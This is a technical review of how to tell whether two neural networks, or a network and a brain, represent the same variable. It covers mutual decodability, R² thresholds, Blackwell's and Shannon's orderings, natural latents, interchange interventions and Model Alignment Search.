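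A relation can be symmetric and transitive without establishing that two variables are the same. Having the same entropy is such a relation, but a coin flip and an election between two candidates can have the same entropy and reveal nothing about each other. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) uses this example to distinguish the amount of information from what the information is about.

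A better argument for the two-way requirement is that if X and Y are the same variable, then anything V can decode from X, it can also decode from Y. V can decode X from X by copying its input, so it must also be able to decode X from Y. By the same reasoning, it must be able to decode Y from X.

The converse also holds if V contains f∘g whenever it contains f and g. Suppose g recovers X exactly from Y, and f predicts some target from X. Then f∘g predicts that target from Y with the same loss. Two variables that are exactly decodable from each other are therefore equally good for predicting every target. Almudévar and Ortega use this step to show that two such representations support the same tasks.

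The first premise is the weak point, because decodability depends on how a model encodes a variable. In the earlier example of a one-hot code and binary digits, a linear decoder could translate in only one direction. Someone who says both models represent the same number would deny that it must be equally readable in both. The two-way requirement therefore applies to a variable in a particular format. Someone who cares only about the number needs a V that can translate between the formats.

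Thobani and colleagues test both directions because that is how one would compare two animals, whereas some earlier researchers wanted symmetric scores because they assumed that similarity should behave like a distance. Thobani and colleagues don't expect perfect prediction in either direction, because two animals may ignore different details of a stimulus.

### When mutual decodability is an equivalence

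For exact decoding, two properties of V are enough to make mutual decodability behave like sameness:

- V contains the identity, the function that copies its input. Every representation is then decodable from itself.
- V is closed under composition, so it contains h∘g whenever it contains g and h. If g recovers Y from X and h recovers Z from Y, then h∘g recovers Z from X.

Exact one-way decodability is reflexive and transitive, which makes it a preorder. Mutual decodability is also symmetric, so it is an equivalence relation and sorts representations into classes. One-way decodability then ranks some of these classes as richer or poorer than others, but leaves many pairs unranked.

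Affine maps and polynomial-time maps have both properties. So do the corrected maps of Thobani and colleagues, if all the networks use the same invertible activation function. When one such map follows another, the activation function at the end of the first cancels its inverse at the start of the second, which leaves two linear maps in a row.

Decoder families with a size limit often aren't closed under composition. Suppose each decoder in V can multiply at most two units together. Model A has four independent bits, each 1 or −1. Model B has those bits and the products x₁x₂ and x₃x₄. Model C has all of B's units and the product x₁x₂x₃x₄. A and B are mutually decodable, and so are B and C, but no decoder in V can compute x₁x₂x₃x₄ from A.

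If the activations X of model A and Y of model B satisfy Y = WX + b and X = UY + c exactly, then applying one affine decoder after the other returns every activation vector that occurs in the data unchanged. W and U need not be inverse matrices. Suppose model A has the units p, q and p + q, and model B has p and q. The decoder from A to B can copy the first two units, and the decoder from B to A can copy both units and add them to get the third. The round trip from A returns any vector that A can produce, but it turns (1, 1, 0), which A never produces, into (1, 1, 2).

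Inexact decoders don't undo each other even on the data. If two variables have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the best linear decoder in each direction multiplies by 0.9. Decoding one way and then back therefore multiplies every value by 0.81.

### Chains of good matches

Scores for trained networks are rarely exactly 1, so a researcher who wants a yes-or-no answer needs a threshold, and this breaks transitivity. Let Y and N be independent with variance 1, and let

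X = 0.9Y + 0.436N

Z = 0.9Y − 0.436N

X and Z also have variance 1. Y has a correlation of 0.9 with each of them, so R² is 0.81 between X and Y and between Y and Z. But the correlation between X and Z is only 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62, which gives an R² of 0.38. With a threshold of 0.8, X would be the same variable as Y, and Y the same as Z, but X would not be the same as Z.

This is the worst case for two correlations of 0.9. In general, if the correlations are positive,

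ρ(X, Z) ≥ ρ₁ρ₂ − √(1 − ρ₁²) √(1 − ρ₂²)

A third link with a correlation of 0.9 can reduce R² to 0.05, and a fourth can reduce it to zero. To guarantee an R² of 0.81 across two links, each link needs an R² of 0.95.

For whole layers, even R² values near 1 give almost no guarantee. Let a and b be independent with variance 1.

| Model | Units |
|---|---|
| A | a |
| B | 10a, b |
| C | a, 10b |

R² is 0.99 from A to B and 1 from B to A. B and C are rescaled copies of each other, so R² is 1 in both directions. Yet R² from A to C is only 0.01, because a accounts for most of the variance in B and hardly any in C. If a study finds that many models each match a single reference model well in both directions, the models may still not match one another.

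### Shannon's and Blackwell's orderings

If V contains every function, Y is exactly decodable from X when X determines Y, meaning H(Y | X) = 0. Shannon studied this ordering of variables in a little-known note. *An information theoretic necessary condition for perfect reconstruction* (2023) explains that he distinguished the information in a variable from its entropy, which measures only its amount. He identified the information with the class of all variables that determine the given variable and are determined by it. For variables with finitely many values, *Intersection Information based on Common Randomness* (2013) describes two members of a class as relabellings of each other.

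Shannon also defined a distance between variables, H(X | Y) + H(Y | X), which is zero exactly when each determines the other. It doesn't make a threshold transitive, but it limits how far apart two variables can be when both are close to a third. If X is within 0.1 bits of Y, and Y is within 0.1 bits of Z, then X is within 0.2 bits of Z.

David Blackwell's ordering, from the early 1950s, extends the idea to noisy observations. It compares experiments, each of which produces a random message that depends on an unknown state of the world. One can write an experiment as a matrix E, with a column of message probabilities for each state. In the notation of *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025), E is more informative than E′ if

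E′ = GE

for some matrix G that has no negative entries and whose columns each sum to 1. G describes a random process that converts E's messages into E′'s without access to the state.

For example, let E reveal a bit exactly, and let E′ reveal it with a 10% chance of error. Flipping the bit 10% of the time turns E into E′. To get E from E′, G would have to contain the entries 1.125 and −0.125, which can't be probabilities, so E is strictly more informative.

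Blackwell proved that this relation holds exactly when someone who sees the message from E can do at least as well in every decision problem as someone who sees the message from E′. *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (2018) gives a version for random variables. Blackwell's theorem is the counterpart, for unlimited decoders, of the argument that mutually decodable variables are equally good for every target.

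Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024), in *When is an Embedder More Promising than Another?*, apply Blackwell's ordering to embedders, models that turn objects such as texts or molecules into vectors. For any two embedders, either each can simulate the other, only one can, or neither can. Usually neither can do so exactly, so the paper uses Le Cam's deficiency, the smallest average error with which one embedder's output can simulate the other's. If A simulates B with a deficiency of 0.05, A's best possible error rate on any classification task is at most 5 percentage points higher than B's. If B in turn simulates C, A can simulate C with a deficiency no greater than the sum of the two, by a triangle inequality stated in *Information in additional observations of a non-parametric experiment that is not estimable* (2020).

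Because deficiency is hard to estimate, Darrin and colleagues instead measure how much one embedder reduces the loss in predicting another. This is usable information with mixtures of Gaussians as the predictor family V. They rank each embedder by its median score as a source for the others. The ranking correlated with performance on 56 language tasks (0.90) and 31 molecular tasks (0.94). One-way prediction is useful for finding the richer of two models, even though it can't define what counts as the same variable.

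Another difference from decoding is that Blackwell's ordering, as *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) points out, uses each experiment's message probabilities separately and ignores how the two sets of messages are related. For example, the two clues from the discussion of stitching each match a fair bit 90% of the time, with independent errors. The two experiments have the same matrix, so they are equivalent in Blackwell's ordering, but each clue predicts the other with an R² of only 0.41.

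The difference disappears for deterministic networks if the state is the whole input. A can then simulate B exactly only if A's activations determine B's, which is Shannon's ordering.

### Combining the two directions in one score

Almudévar and Ortega enforce the two-way requirement by taking the lower of the two R² values. A high score means that both directions work, but a low score is ambiguous. In the earlier example, where A has the units s and u, B has s and v, and the R² values are 0.909 and 0.1, the score is 0.1. Two models that predict each other with an R² of 0.1 in both directions get the same score, so you can't tell from the score that one direction in the example works well or that the models match perfectly on s.

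The harmonic mean, which Kostousov and colleagues use, also penalizes a gap, but less severely, since it can be almost twice the lower value. For 0.909 and 0.1 it is 0.18, the same as for two single-unit models with a correlation of about 0.42, even though the first two models share one feature exactly and differ in the rest, while the single-unit models have only a noisy relationship.

Thobani and colleagues take the ordinary average of the scores in the two directions. This doesn't require the variable to be decodable both ways, because a perfect score in one direction and zero in the other gives 0.5.

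The choice of how to combine the two directions' scores can determine whether two systems appear to have become more alike. When Kostousov and colleagues concentrated their network's variance, the minimum and the harmonic mean both rose, but the ordinary average fell from an estimated 36% to 31% because forward predictivity fell by more than reverse predictivity rose. Reporting both scores avoids this problem and adds only one number.

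### Defining similarity through the input

Almudévar and Ortega's formal definition of similarity doesn't mention prediction between the two models. Let S be the input, and let Z₁ and Z₂ be two representations of it. They are similar if neither adds to what the other reveals about S:

I(S; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(S; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

The first quantity equals H(Z₂ | Z₁) − H(Z₂ | S, Z₁). In a deterministic network, S determines Z₂, so the second term is zero for discrete activations. The definition then requires Z₁ and Z₂ to determine each other, as in Shannon's equivalence.

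For a limited decoder, the corresponding quantity is

I_V(S → Z₂ | Z₁) = H_V(Z₂ | Z₁) − H_V(Z₂ | S, Z₁)

Almudévar and Ortega again drop the second term because the network is deterministic, and what remains leads to R². Dropping the term is valid only if V can compute Z₂ from S and Z₁. H_V(Z₂ | S, Z₁) is the lowest loss that a decoder in V can achieve given the input S as well as Z₁. An affine decoder usually can't compute the same function as a deep network, so some error remains even when it is given the whole input.

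Three independent bits show how much this matters. Let S consist of x₁, x₂ and x₃, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let

Z₁ = x₁x₂

Z₂ = x₁x₃

Z₁ and Z₂ are independent, so the best affine prediction of Z₂ from Z₁ is zero, with a mean squared error of 1. Adding the three input bits leaves the error at 1, because Z₂ is uncorrelated with each of them. The difference between the two terms is therefore zero, and the same is true with Z₁ and Z₂ swapped. By the definition with both terms, these two independent variables are perfectly similar, even though R² is zero in both directions.

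The score that Almudévar and Ortega use in their experiments is thus better than the definition behind it. If R² is 1 in both directions, the definition also holds, because no error remains for the input to remove. But the example shows that the definition can hold even when R² is not 1 in both directions. It would be simpler to define similarity under V as exact mutual decodability and leave the input out.

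### Alternatives to the two-way requirement

Two pairs of models help compare the alternatives. In the clock pair, model A has a 24-unit one-hot code for the hour, and model B has a single unit that is 1 before noon and −1 after. All hours are equally likely. R² is 1 from A to B and 1/23, or about 0.04, from B to A. In the large pair, each model has 1,000 independent units of equal variance. One unit, s, is the same in both, and all the others are unrelated. R² is 0.001 in both directions.

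| Criterion | Clock pair | Large pair |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual decodability: does each layer predict the other? | No | No |
| Containment: does one layer determine the other? | Yes, A determines B | No |
| Shared third variable: what can a decoder read from both layers? | The half of the day | s |
| Natural latent: does one shared variable account for all dependence between the layers? | Yes, the half of the day | Yes, s |
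| Matched subspace: how many directions match? | 1 of A's 23, and B's only one | 1 of 1,000 in each |

One-way decodability is a reasonable definition of containment but a poor definition of sameness. In the clock pair, "containment" describes the relation better than "different" does, because A's variable refines B's by dividing each half of the day into 12 hours. *Semantic Compression with Information Lattice Learning* (2024) describes this relation using partitions, where a finer variable divides the possible outcomes into smaller groups. But for a limited V, what looks like refinement may only be a difference in format, as with the one-hot code and the binary digits. In the large pair, containment fails in both directions, so it does not capture the feature the models share.

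A researcher can look for a third variable T that V can read from both layers, instead of predicting one layer from the other. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) recounts that Shannon called the richest such variable the common variable of X and Y. This criterion gives a natural answer for both pairs. It isn't an equivalence relation, because A may share one feature with B and B a different one with C, but sharing a feature doesn't have to be transitive.

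With unlimited decoders, the exact version can find too much or too little in common between the models. If every text has its own activations in both models, the common variable is the text itself. If each model has a copy of one bit and the copies disagree once in a thousand inputs, the only common variable is a constant, because a function of one copy must equal a function of the other for all four combinations of the two bits, and only constant functions satisfy this. A useful version therefore needs a limited V and some tolerance for error.

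Comparing units one at a time can also miss a shared variable such as the product of two bits, which carries no information about either bit alone.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its internal variable is a function of another agent's. The two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each has an internal variable, or latent, that accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so that they are independent given the latent. Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent a mediator. A latent is redundant if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own, and natural if it is both a mediator and redundant. In a gas at equilibrium, for example, temperature is approximately natural for two regions that are far enough apart, because one can measure it in either region and it accounts for what their detailed states have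 in common.

Their main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Once the mediator's value is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent. The redundant latent is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. Two independent variables that are always equal must be constant, so the redundant latent can take only one value.

If both agents' latents are natural, each is a mediator and redundant, so each determines the other. Two-way decodability then follows from how the latents relate to the world, so we don't need to compare the agents directly. If only the first agent's latent is natural, the theorem guarantees only that the second agent's latent determines it. No weaker condition would guarantee even this. X₁ and X₂ are both mediators, so the second agent might use either as its latent. For the guarantee to hold, each must therefore determine the first agent's latent, which is the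 redundancy condition.

The theorem also tolerates small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the result for the first. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result. This is another fine and coarse pair, because the bias nearly determines which side was more common but remains very uncertain when only that side is known.

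A looser definition allows latents that neither part of the world determines, as long as X₂ adds no information about the latent once X₁ is known, and vice versa. These "stochastic" latents can differ between agents, since adding independent noise to one gives another. The blog post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists") set out to prove that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate deterministic one does too. The original proof contained an invalid step, but a new proof followed a year later.

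The theorem has two limits when used to compare networks. "Determines" allows any function, however hard to compute, so an agent could encrypt its latent and still satisfy the theorem. Also, a layer of a trained network is not guaranteed to mediate between two parts of the world.

The conditions can also test the layers themselves, with A's layer as X₁ and B's as X₂, as in the table. This test is stricter than searching for a shared third variable. Suppose each model in the large pair also had a Gaussian unit, and the two units had a correlation of 0.5. A decoder could still read s from both layers, but s would no longer account for everything the layers share, and they would have no exact natural latent.

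**Matched subspaces.** For affine decoders, canonical correlation analysis finds the shared third variable. If a weighted sum of A's units always equals a weighted sum of B's, that sum lies in the span of the matched directions whose canonical correlation is 1. A researcher can allow for noise by lowering the cutoff, for example to 0.95, and report how many directions pass and how much of each model's variance they account for.

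The main danger is overfitting. Two unrelated layers, each with 1,000 linearly independent units, have at least 501 canonical correlations of exactly 1 on any 1,500 inputs. This is because each layer's activations span 1,000 dimensions of a space that has only 1,499 after centering, so the two spans must share at least 501 dimensions. Matches are therefore evidence only if they also hold on new inputs.

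This approach keeps the two-way requirement but applies it to parts of the layers. In the large pair, A's readout of s and B's readout of s predict each other perfectly, although neither layer predicts the other. In the clock pair, the readouts for the half of the day also predict each other perfectly. Two models can therefore share a variable without mutual decodability between their layers, so a low reverse R² for whole layers doesn't rule out a shared variable.

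A linear fit between two single-number readouts has the same R² in both directions, so requiring decodability both ways adds nothing. The requirement matters for variables with several dimensions, such as an object's position in space. If A has all three coordinates and B has only two, B's position can be decoded from A's, but not the reverse.

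## When decoding both ways is still not sameness

Two readouts can predict each other perfectly and still hold different variables. The variables may match only on the inputs the researcher tested. Even if they match on every possible input, one model may use its variable while the other does not.

### Colour and shape

Suppose half the test images show a red circle and the other half show a blue square. Model A has one unit, c, which is 1 for red and −1 for blue, whatever the shape. Model B has one unit, s, which is 1 for circles and −1 for squares, whatever the colour. On these images c always equals s, so a decoder that copies its input has an R² of 1 in both directions.

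No choice of V distinguishes c from s, as long as the decoders can copy their input. The mutual information between c and s is 1 bit, the maximum. Looking for a shared third variable or a natural latent doesn't distinguish them either, because both depend only on the joint distribution of the activations, in which c and s are the same variable.

Now add red squares and blue circles. What happens to R² depends on how many there are, and on whether the researcher fits a new decoder or keeps the old one, which copies its input:

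| Test images | Colour and shape match | R², new decoder | R², old decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only matching | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Mostly matching | 95% | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| All four combinations equally often | 50% | 0 | −1 |
| Only mismatching | 0% | 1 | −3 |

In the best test images, colour and shape vary independently, so no decoder can predict s from c. If every image is a mismatch, a new decoder can get a perfect score by flipping the sign, so the researcher has to keep the old decoder. A few mismatches among many ordinary images are also easy to overlook, because a researcher might attribute an R² of 0.81 to noise. Scoring the mismatches separately avoids this, because the old decoder gets every one of them wrong.

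Decodability therefore depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on V. The same problem can arise in language models. Suppose one model has a direction for whether a statement is true, and another has a direction for whether most people believe it. The two directions agree on most ordinary facts, so telling them apart requires inputs that include common misconceptions.

Similarity scores for trained networks depend on the inputs. Klabunde and colleagues describe a comparison of networks trained on ordinary images with networks trained on images in which a few pixels revealed the class. The location of those pixels affected how similar the networks looked under RSA. They also report that changing the input distribution significantly changed CKA scores, although pairs of models that were similar on familiar inputs tended to be similar on unfamiliar ones too. The strength of this tendency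 depended heavily on the dataset.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) measures how consistent model similarity is across datasets by computing CKA for many pairs of models on each dataset, then correlating the scores between datasets. If the correlation is low, a different dataset would change which models look alike.

Partial overlap between features seems less harmful than the perfect overlap in the example. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), RSA was most sensitive to the feature the networks had learned to report, even when another feature was fairly strongly correlated with it.

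All this assumes that the researcher knows which features to separate, but real images have too many features to vary them all independently. The researcher can instead generate inputs that one model can't distinguish and check whether the other model can. Athanasiadis and colleagues used this method to find stitched networks that use different cues. They note that Jones and colleagues had already computed CKA on such images in 2022.

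### Readable but unused

The second problem remains even with better test inputs. Suppose colour and shape vary independently, and A and B each have a layer with two units, c for colour and s for shape. The layers are identical, so each can be decoded from the other with an R² of 1 on any set of images. But A's output depends only on c and B's only on s, so B's colour unit has no effect on what B outputs.

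*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, warns that a probe may read "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never access. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) adds that language models can encode linguistic properties that they don't need for the task they learned. To test whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it from the activations and see whether the model gets worse at its task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts a 2021 study in which Elazar and colleagues did this and found that how well a probe reads a property need not correlate with how much the task depends on it.

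Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts objects and found mismatches in both directions between what can be decoded from a token and what the network uses. The network has one activation vector, or token, for each image patch, and a summary token from which it produces its answer. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens. To test whether the network used a token, they copied that token's activations from a run on one image into a run on another image with a different number of objects.

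| Token | Layers | Probe reads the total | Copying changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Object | Final | Above 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary | Middle | Above 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary | Final | Above 90% accuracy | Yes |

The middle-layer object tokens seem to encode a rough count. When Huang and Chang copied one of these tokens from a three-object image into a run on a one-object image, the model's answer rose to two but never to three.

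The result for the final object tokens is less surprising, because the answer comes from the summary token, and the object tokens can't affect it once the summary token has stopped collecting information from other tokens. Copying a single token may also have no effect because many other tokens contain the same information, so a copy that has no effect is weaker evidence than one that does.

### Interchange interventions

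The interchange interventions described earlier also copy activations from one run to another, but they test whether a network has a particular variable. Consider a network that reads a list of objects, then a signal to stop, and must then write one response for each object. A simple algorithm for this keeps a single number, the Count. It adds 1 for each object and subtracts 1 for each response, and it ends the list when the Count reaches zero. To test whether the network has such a variable, a researcher can do the following:

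1. Run the network on a target list and pause after two objects.
2. Run it on a source list, pause after five objects, and record its state.
3. Copy the part of the state that supposedly holds the Count from the source run into the target run.
4. Send the stop signal and let the target run continue.

Without the swap, the network would write two responses. If the copied part holds the Count and the network uses it, the network will write five after the swap. That is what the algorithm would do if its Count were 5 and everything else stayed the same, which is called the counterfactual behaviour. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same criterion for a successful swap. A part that is readable but unused fails this test, because the network still writes two.

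The difficult step is finding the part to copy, because a variable rarely has a unit to itself. Suppose the network also tracks its phase, 0 while reading and 1 while responding, and its two units are

u₁ = Count − phase

u₂ = Count + phase

Suppose the target has a Count of 2 in the responding phase, so its units are 1 and 3. The source has a Count of 5 in the reading phase, so its units are both 5. Copying only u₂ from the source gives the target units of 1 and 5, which means a Count of 3 instead of the intended 5, and a phase of 2, which doesn't exist. Copying both units transfers the Count, but also the phase.

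An alignment map solves this. Here it is a rotation that separates Count from phase, and swapping only the Count turns the units into 4 and 6, which is a Count of 5 in the responding phase. With h for the state, Q for the rotation and D for a matrix that keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the new state is

h_new = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Q h_target + D Q h_source]

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method for learning Q. The network's weights stay frozen while training adjusts Q until swaps produce the counterfactual behaviour. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

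### Model Alignment Search

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends this method to two networks. Each network gets its own rotation (and one overall scaling factor), and training adjusts both so that the first k coordinates of the rotated states hold the variable in the same form. A value from A can then replace the value in B:

h_new = Q_B⁻¹[(I − D)Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A]

Training uses all four kinds of swap (A to A, A to B, B to A and B to B), and the final score is the accuracy of the worst one. A high score means that each network uses the variable and that either network can use the other's values. This is a two-way requirement like mutual decodability, but it applies to behaviour.

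Grant trained GRUs and LSTMs, which carry a state from one token to the next, and small two-layer transformers. Grant trained each type from at least two random seeds, and each network learned one task to more than 99.99% accuracy.

| Task | What the network must write after n objects |
|---|---|
| Multi-Object | n responses, using a different token from the objects |
| Same-Object | n responses, using the same token as the objects |
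| Modulo | As many responses as the remainder when n is divided by 4 |
| Rounding | n rounded to the nearest multiple of 3 |

Modulo is a good test of whether two networks share a variable. A Modulo network could keep the full number of objects while it reads, or only the remainder. If it keeps only the remainder, a Multi-Object network can't get the full count from it, so the worst-case score will be low even if the reverse swap works well. Grant charts the Modulo and Rounding scores without giving exact values.

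The Count was interchangeable between Multi-Object GRUs from different seeds. The same was true of all task-relevant information together, for recurrent networks in general.

Grant also compared GRUs trained to count with GRUs trained on arithmetic, which are given the number of operations in a problem and then perform them one at a time. The counting networks' Count variable was interchangeable with the arithmetic networks' number of remaining operations. It matched their running total less well, even when Grant restricted the total to the same range of values. So a network that handles two kinds of number may have only one in a form that a counting network can use. This fits how the variables change, because the number of remaining operations falls by one at each step while the running total changes by varying amounts.

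#### Transformers and correlational scores

Swap accuracy disagreed most with the correlational scores for the hidden states of two transformers. The states looked similar under RSA (0.78) and very similar under CKA (0.96), but swaps between them had an accuracy of only 0.087. At the embedding layer, where each token enters the network, swapping the variable for how much the token changes the Count had an accuracy of 0.961, higher than the RSA score.

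The score of 0.087 doesn't show that the two transformers have different variables. Earlier work by Grant and colleagues found that such transformers recompute the answer from the whole list at every step instead of keeping a running count. Changing the state at one position therefore has little effect, even if the new state comes from the same network. The score is the worst result among the four kinds of swap, so a failure within one network is enough to make it low. A low between-network score points to a difference only if the within-network scores are high. For cases like this, Grant proposes a variant that swaps the states at many positions at once.

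#### Stitching and one-way maps

Grant's method becomes a form of stitching if it treats all task-relevant information as a single variable and trains swaps in only one direction. The full method is stricter because, when it swaps one variable, such as the Count, it must leave the rest of the target's state unchanged, whereas a stitch may overwrite the whole state.

A linear map trained in one direction transferred the Count between the Same-Object GRUs, but the two-way method did not. Grant suggests a possible explanation but doesn't test it. Suppose z counts the objects and y the responses, and the network stops when y reaches z. A third component, x, equals z + y but has no effect on the output. The Count is z − y, which a linear map can also compute using x, as 2z − x. The map can put the result in the other network's z and set its y to zero. That network then behaves correctly, although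 neither network has a separate coordinate for the Count.

A shared set of coordinates also saves work. Comparing ten networks takes ten rotations, one per network, instead of 90 stitches, one per ordered pair. In principle it also prevents a chain of good matches from ending in a poor match between the first and last networks, because every network translates into the same coordinates. But Grant's experiments compared only two networks at a time, so they don't show how well one rotation per network would work for ten.

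### What interventions can't settle

Swaps still can't distinguish colour from shape when the two always vary together in the test images. Suppose A names an image's class from its colour and B from its shape, and the researcher tests only red circles and blue squares. Copying A's colour value into B makes B give the source image's class, and the reverse swap works too. Accuracy is perfect for all four kinds of swap. The researcher still needs red squares and blue circles, this time as sources. If both models held shape, copying A's value for a red square into B should make B answer "square", but the value represents red, so B answers "circle".

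Interventions also need a behaviour to score. In the earlier example, B ignored its colour unit when it reported shapes, but it might use that unit if someone asked it to name the colour, so "unused" only means unused in the tasks the researcher tried. For open-ended text, often no simple algorithm can supply the counterfactual behaviour. When Grant compared language models trained on toxic and harmless text, he used what the source model had gone on to write as the expected behaviour. This makes the method usable, but the intervention then transfers everything that affects the text, so its success is little evidence about any particular variable.

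#### States the model never enters

A more technical objection is that a swap can create a state that the network never reaches by itself, like the phase of 2 in the counting example. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping coordinates must eventually do this unless the natural activations fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Suppose the activations instead fill a disc of radius r around zero, and two inputs give the states (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

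They also measured three common intervention methods on trained networks, including a version of distributed alignment search. All three produced states further from the natural ones than natural states are from each other.

Such a state is harmless if its unusual features don't affect the later layers, but misleading if it activates a part of the network that is normally inactive. In the disc example, u₁ + u₂ never exceeds about 1.41r, so a unit that computes ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1.5r) always outputs zero on natural inputs. After the swap, it outputs 0.5r. If that pushes the network's output towards the expected answer, the swap succeeds through a route that the network never uses on natural inputs.

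Interventions still have some value, but a successful swap is more convincing if the resulting state looks natural. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty when they trained the alignment. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty brought the swapped states closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. They describe it as a first step. The alignment maps themselves still need to be limited, because unrestricted maps can make almost any algorithm fit.

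#### Brains that can be read but not changed

With most brain data, researchers have recordings but can't write new activity into the neurons. Grant proposes the same kind of penalty for this case. Suppose a swap should leave the brain with a Count of 5 in the responding phase. The researcher searches the recordings for a moment when the subject really had five responses left to give. The activity at that moment is called the counterfactual latent vector, and training pulls the swapped state towards it. The total loss is

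λ(L_distance + L_angle) + (1 − λ)L_behaviour

The first two terms penalize distance from the recorded vector and difference in direction from it. The third is the usual behavioural loss, computed only for swaps into the artificial network. The constant λ sets the balance between the terms.

Grant tested this on two counting GRUs, treating one as if it were a brain. The rotation learned for that network without the penalty didn't allow accurate swaps into it, but adding the penalty recovered much of the full method's accuracy. A map fitted only to the recorded vectors, with no behavioural loss, did little better than the rotation learned without the penalty.

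In this test, Grant could check the result by performing the swaps. Swaps in a real brain would require stimulating neurons, though fitting the rotation beforehand would mean far fewer stimulation trials. The method also assumes that the researcher knows which variables the brain holds at each moment. In a counting task, the researcher can infer them from what the subject has seen and done, but for most recordings of people looking at photographs, nobody has a list of these variables.

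### When shared information is enough

For some purposes it doesn't matter whether a model uses a variable. Suppose a company has a probe that detects toxic text from model A's activations and wants the same detector for model B. If a map translates B's activations into A's, the company can apply the old probe to the translated activations. Chen, Merullo and colleagues transferred probes between language models in much this way (see the first section). The detector doesn't depend on whether B uses toxicity to choose its next word. An interchange test could mislead the company, because it would reject a variable that B ignores but the probe can still read.

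This is a good argument for a purely informational notion of sameness, and it requires decoding in only one direction. But it assumes the detector's future inputs will resemble those used to fit the map. The maps between LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma were much less accurate on customer reviews and trivia answers than on the neutral texts used to fit them. In the colour-and-shape example, a probe for red moved from A to B works on other images but fails on red squares.

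Transferring a label from one model to another is riskier than transferring a probe. A researcher might name A's unit "red" and give B's unit the same name because the two always agree. If B's unit tracks shape, the name is wrong even while every prediction is right, and changing the unit to alter how B handles colour will alter how it handles shape. Shared information is enough for prediction on familiar inputs, but explaining or editing a model also requires inputs on which the candidate variables differ and evidence that the model uses them.

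### Preserving the same transformations

Another criterion that needs no intervention compares changes between inputs. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (Kamitani, 2026) tests whether a change such as "from inanimate to animate" has corresponding effects in a brain and an image network.

The test describes each image by its position in a third space, usually the activations of another model. Let Δ be the difference between two images in that space. One linear map, Φ_B, predicts the resulting change in brain activity, and another, Φ_M, predicts the change in the network. A third, η, translates brain activity into network activations. If both systems preserve the change, then predicting it in the network directly should give the same result as predicting it in the brain and translating:

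Φ_M(Δ) ≈ η(Φ_B(Δ))

Kamitani measures the mismatch, repeats the test with a map from the network to the brain, and averages the two results. A score of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 is the score after shuffling the pairs of images.

In an artificial test, the "brain" held five independent factors: two for position and one each for scale, angle and colour. One model kept only position and another kept only the other three. The top canonical correlation with the brain was about 0.99 for both models, so this measure didn't distinguish them. Each model scored about 0.02 on the factors it kept and 0.57 on those it lacked when the factors were scored one at a time.

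A model with no information about any factor also scored about 0.57, well below the supposed chance level of 1, probably because the score averages two directions. If a model ignores scale, both routes from brain to model correctly predict that changing the scale has no effect on the model, and only the routes from model to brain disagree. The average therefore hides a one-way relationship. The separate scores for the two directions, which Kamitani gives in an appendix, are more informative.

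In a comparison of brain scans from five people with three image networks, animacy had the best score at 0.39 (lower is better), and the next best feature scored 0.52. Features related to meaning matched best between higher visual areas and deeper layers, while simpler visual features matched best between early areas and shallow layers. These results come from a single dataset and depend on the choice of the third space, which determines which changes the researcher can test.

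The criterion helps show which features two systems share, but it is no stricter than exact linear decoding. If Y = WX + b on every input, any change in X produces W times that change in Y, so every transformation of X carries over to Y. The colour unit and the shape unit would also pass this test, as long as every red object is a circle.
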